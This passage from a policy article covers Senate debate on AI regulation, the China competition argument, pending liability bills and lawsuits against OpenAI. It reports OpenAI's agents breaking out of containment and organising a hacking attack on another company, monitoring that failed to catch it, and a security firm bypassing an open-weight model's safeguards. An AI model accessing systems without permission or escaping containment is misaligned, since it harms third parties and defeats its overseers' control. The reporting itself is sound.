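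Hawley also objected to the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law. He accused them of admitting their product was out of control while denying responsibility for it, and of wanting to write the rules themselves. His suspicion is understandable, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Without an exemption or clear guidance, the kind of slowdown Kokotajlo wants would probably require a government order.

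In response to the hearing, an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In its statement, the company did not take a position on Hawley's liability plan. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules earlier in September.

### The argument about China

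Most other Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but stressed the uses of AI in law enforcement and the armed forces. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

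Members of both parties shared the worry. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits.

Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its tightly controlled economy and society.

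Gallego was right that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear agents it cannot control. But his evidence concerns censorship, and a government that censors the public may still let a favoured laboratory take risks. The United States could test his theory by seeking an agreement with China. Such an agreement would also resolve Peters's dilemma.

Ernst's objection applies mainly to Kokotajlo's plan. Incident reports, audits and liability would cost money and could delay some models, but they would not stop American companies from developing AI. Even Kokotajlo's plan might help China less than Ernst feared. LaCasse reports the argument that slower American progress would also slow China's most advanced developers, presumably because they learn from American models.

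Foreign models expose a weakness in the liability bills. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so a user could run it almost anywhere, and an American victim might struggle to sue Moonshot. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers of AI systems to register, which might help, but it could not recall a model that people had already copied.

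### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's existing computer-access law. The group seeks no money, only an order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was a serious incident.

LASST faces two obstacles. California's law, like the federal one, generally requires that someone knowingly accessed a computer, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts. The law also gives owners or lessees of the affected systems or data the right to sue if they have suffered a loss, and LASST would need to explain how it qualifies. If LASST wins, OpenAI would have to keep its agents contained or risk violating a court order each time one broke out.

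California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). An argument about foreseeability fits the July facts much better than one about the agents' intent, because it concerns what the company should have expected.

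OpenAI's best defence is probably that nobody could have expected hundreds of isolated agents to organise an attack on another company. Even Cotra, who studies such risks, was shocked. But OpenAI's staff had already received warnings, and California does not have to show that they foresaw every detail. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in suggests that better monitoring was possible, although courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness.

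The lawsuits may also produce information that Congress could not get by asking. Each side in an American civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other. If California's case reaches that stage, OpenAI may have to hand over the logs it did not release to House Democrats, though a judge could keep them secret.

### The bills and the new Congress

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward another liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This addresses the weakness in Hawley's product analogy, because Hugging Face was a third party and not a customer. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch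 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect | Stage reached by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal testing of advanced AI | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Hawley and Durbin | Product liability for AI systems | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Liability for hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October |
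| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft released on 7 October |

Accounts differ on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it, and LaCasse describes it as a plan.

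None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The same deadline applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July. Sponsors can reintroduce expired bills, but the legislative process starts over.

They will do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both houses by wide margins in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena is an order to testify or produce documents, so Altman might find it harder to decline next time.

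Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but Blumenthal, Murphy and the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat will be in the majority. The senior Democrat may decide what happens to the testing bill. Durbin, Ernst and Peters all announced in 2025 that they would not run again, so Hawley will need a new partner to replace Durbin on the AI LEAD Act.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might accept a narrow law on incident reporting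 or hacking by agents, but almost certainly not a cap on AI research.
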